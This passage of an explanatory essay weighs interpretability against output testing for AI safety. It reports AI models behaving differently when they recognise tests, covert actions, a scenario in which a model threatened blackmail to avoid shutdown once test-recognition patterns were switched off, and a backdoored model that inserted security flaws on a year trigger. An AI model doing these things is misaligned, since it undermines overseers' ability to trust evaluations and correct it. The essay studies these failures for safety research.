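|---|---|---|
| Steer a model's answers | Add a direction to its activations | Simply putting instructions in the prompt often works better |
| Erase knowledge of one concept | Use autoencoder features to choose which parameters to edit | Accuracy on the concept fell almost to guessing, with less damage to other abilities than rival methods caused |
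| Keep a model ignorant of biological threats | Filter the training data, without studying internals | The model still resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on the forbidden material |
| Help an AI agent audit another model | Give it tools that describe activations in words | No clear gain over prompts alone |

Autoencoders were better for erasing a concept but worse for detecting harmful requests, so neither result settles how useful they are in general. The comparisons do show why researchers should always include a simple alternative. Without one, they may be impressed by a method that changes a model's behaviour as intended, even though adding a sentence to the prompt would have the same effect.

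### Studying models from the top down

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that more than a decade of mechanistic interpretability had produced little of use. Their examples include saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and a DeepMind study of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The researchers found attention heads that pick out the letter of the correct answer. But when they changed the letters that labelled the answers, their account of how those heads worked was only partly right.

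Hendrycks and Hiscott think the failures have a common cause. Like Holtzman and colleagues, they regard a large model as a complex system, and they argue that an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of what produces the model's behaviour. They want AI researchers to work from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns. Hendrycks helped develop one such method, representation engineering, which looks for broad patterns in the activations without tracing the circuits that produce them.

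A common way to steer a model toward honesty is to compare its activations in examples of honest and dishonest answers. Suppose two activations average 2 and 1 in the honest examples, and 1 and 3 in the dishonest ones. The difference, 1 and −2, is the direction for honesty. Adding half of it to activations of 1.5 and 2 changes them to 2 and 1. A researcher can do this while the model is writing, without knowing which parts of the network produced the difference, much as doctors used ether without knowing how it worked.

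Their criticism of the practical record is largely fair, and the poor results for autoencoders support it. It is less convincing as a forecast, because few people worked on the internals of language models for most of that decade, and the Jacobian lens came later. Top-down methods also have failures. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions often work less well on tasks that differ somewhat from the examples used to find them. For example, a direction that makes a model more honest about medicine might do little for its honesty about money.

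Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explaining a model from its smallest parts upwards, but not to learning about it by experiment.

### Useful tasks or complete explanations

In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who had led the study of modular addition, and colleagues at DeepMind announced that they had stopped aiming for a complete account of a model and turned to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They choose tasks that researchers can measure on today's models and that resemble problems expected with more powerful ones, and they use whatever method works best, even one that ignores the model's internals. The auditing game is a good task by this standard because researchers could check whether each team had found the hidden objective.

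Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, defended the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering the whole model. As Barez and colleagues summarise the position, partial understanding cannot rule out a dangerous mechanism in the part nobody has examined. Gao admits that present tools are far from achieving this aim. He proposes to measure progress with lenient tests and tighten them as methods improve. One test is whether people can use a feature's description to predict when the feature will be active, and another is whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

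The two sides disagree mainly about what to do while full understanding is out of reach. The pragmatists can show results sooner and notice quickly when a method fails. Choosing the tasks is hard for them, though, because finding a planted objective may be much easier than finding one that arose by accident. Gao's programme doesn't rely on such substitute tasks, but it has succeeded mostly on small networks, and a complete explanation of a leading model may come too late to be useful or never come.

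The Jacobian lens suggests that researchers need not choose so sharply between general questions and measurable safety tasks. Its inventors began by asking which activations a model can put into words, and they developed a way to train models and a way to audit them. A strict rule that every project must begin with a measurable safety task might have excluded this work. But they made their case by changing models' answers and behaviour in ways that others can measure, as the pragmatists ask.

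### Whether testing outputs could be enough

If tests of a model's outputs could show whether it is safe, much of the work on its internals would be unnecessary for that purpose. Such tests are fast and inexpensive, and a single harmful answer proves that the model can give one. They can also help forecast rare failures. Barez and colleagues describe work by Jones and others, who measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each query in a small sample. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could estimate it for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tried.

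Extrapolating from tests works only if the model behaves the same way in use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by withholding information from users. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also measured evaluation awareness, which is how often a model recognises that it is being tested. This rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run at OpenAI.

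Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Rule-breaking measured in tests | Rule-breaking in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 20.6% | 4.0% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 5% |

The error is still modest at 20.6%. But a tester who saw the measured rate fall from 4.9% to 0.25% might conclude that the model had improved, when it had only become better at recognising tests. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test only partly solves this, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

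Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where the model read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Some earlier models had threatened blackmail in this situation, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. However, internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with testing, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

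This experiment needed both kinds of evidence, because the model looked safe judging by its outputs, and the active patterns alone did not show what it would do if it believed the emails were real. The result is strong evidence against relying only on ordinary tests. It does not measure how the model behaves in use, because customers do not receive the edited model, and switching off "fictional" might affect its behaviour in ways unrelated to recognising tests.

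In 2024, Evan Hubinger and others demonstrated a related weakness by planting a trigger in a model. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who tried only 2023 would have found nothing wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers could later detect the trigger using linear probes on the model's activations, which rated a randomly chosen case with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99% of the time.

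Even a highly accurate probe may not be good enough for monitoring a product. Suppose a probe catches 99% of dangerous conversations and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones, and one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million conversations, it would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous ones, but also about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1% of its alarms would be genuine, so a company would need a further check before acting on them.

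*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists confounded evaluations and unfaithful interpretability tools among 18 basic problems. Using evaluations and interpretability tools together helps most when they miss different models. If each misses 30% of dangerous models, together they miss 9% when the misses are unrelated, but still 30% when both fail on the same models. A model good enough to recognise tests might also be among the hardest to interpret, so both methods could miss it.

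### Whether understanding makes models safer

In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that understanding how models work can help make them safer, but that nobody has shown it does so in general. They expect internal analysis to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that output tests miss, and they recommend it as one safeguard among several. They also accept that the need for it could shrink if better training prevents such failures.

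Their funding advice is close to Peirce's rule. Before investing heavily in mechanistic work, a funder should estimate how much safety it would add compared with spending the same amount on alternatives such as output tests or safety training. Nobody has good figures for this comparison. The evidence supports funding more experiments on models' internals, particularly where output tests are known to fail, but it does not show that this work deserves more money than the alternatives.

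They worry most about false confidence. Suppose a team has examined 30% of a model's computation and found no mechanism for deception. One could still be in the other 70%. A team might check the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to bad behaviour and miss a harmful one whose description sounds harmless. A team that finds and removes a deceptive circuit might not notice that a backup has taken over.

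Substitutes such as the one used for the Dallas prompt can also mislead researchers, because the original model may contain a mechanism that the substitute lacks. Researchers can check a mechanism they have found by intervening on the original, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. When they find no mechanism, they have nothing to intervene on, so claims that a mechanism is absent are harder to check.

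Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how much they examined. For example, a team should write that it found no deceptive circuit among the connections with the top 10% of importance scores, not that the model has none. Barez and colleagues also want developers to keep checking their tools after release. A steering direction that stops working produces no error message, so developers will notice only if they are still testing the model's behavior.
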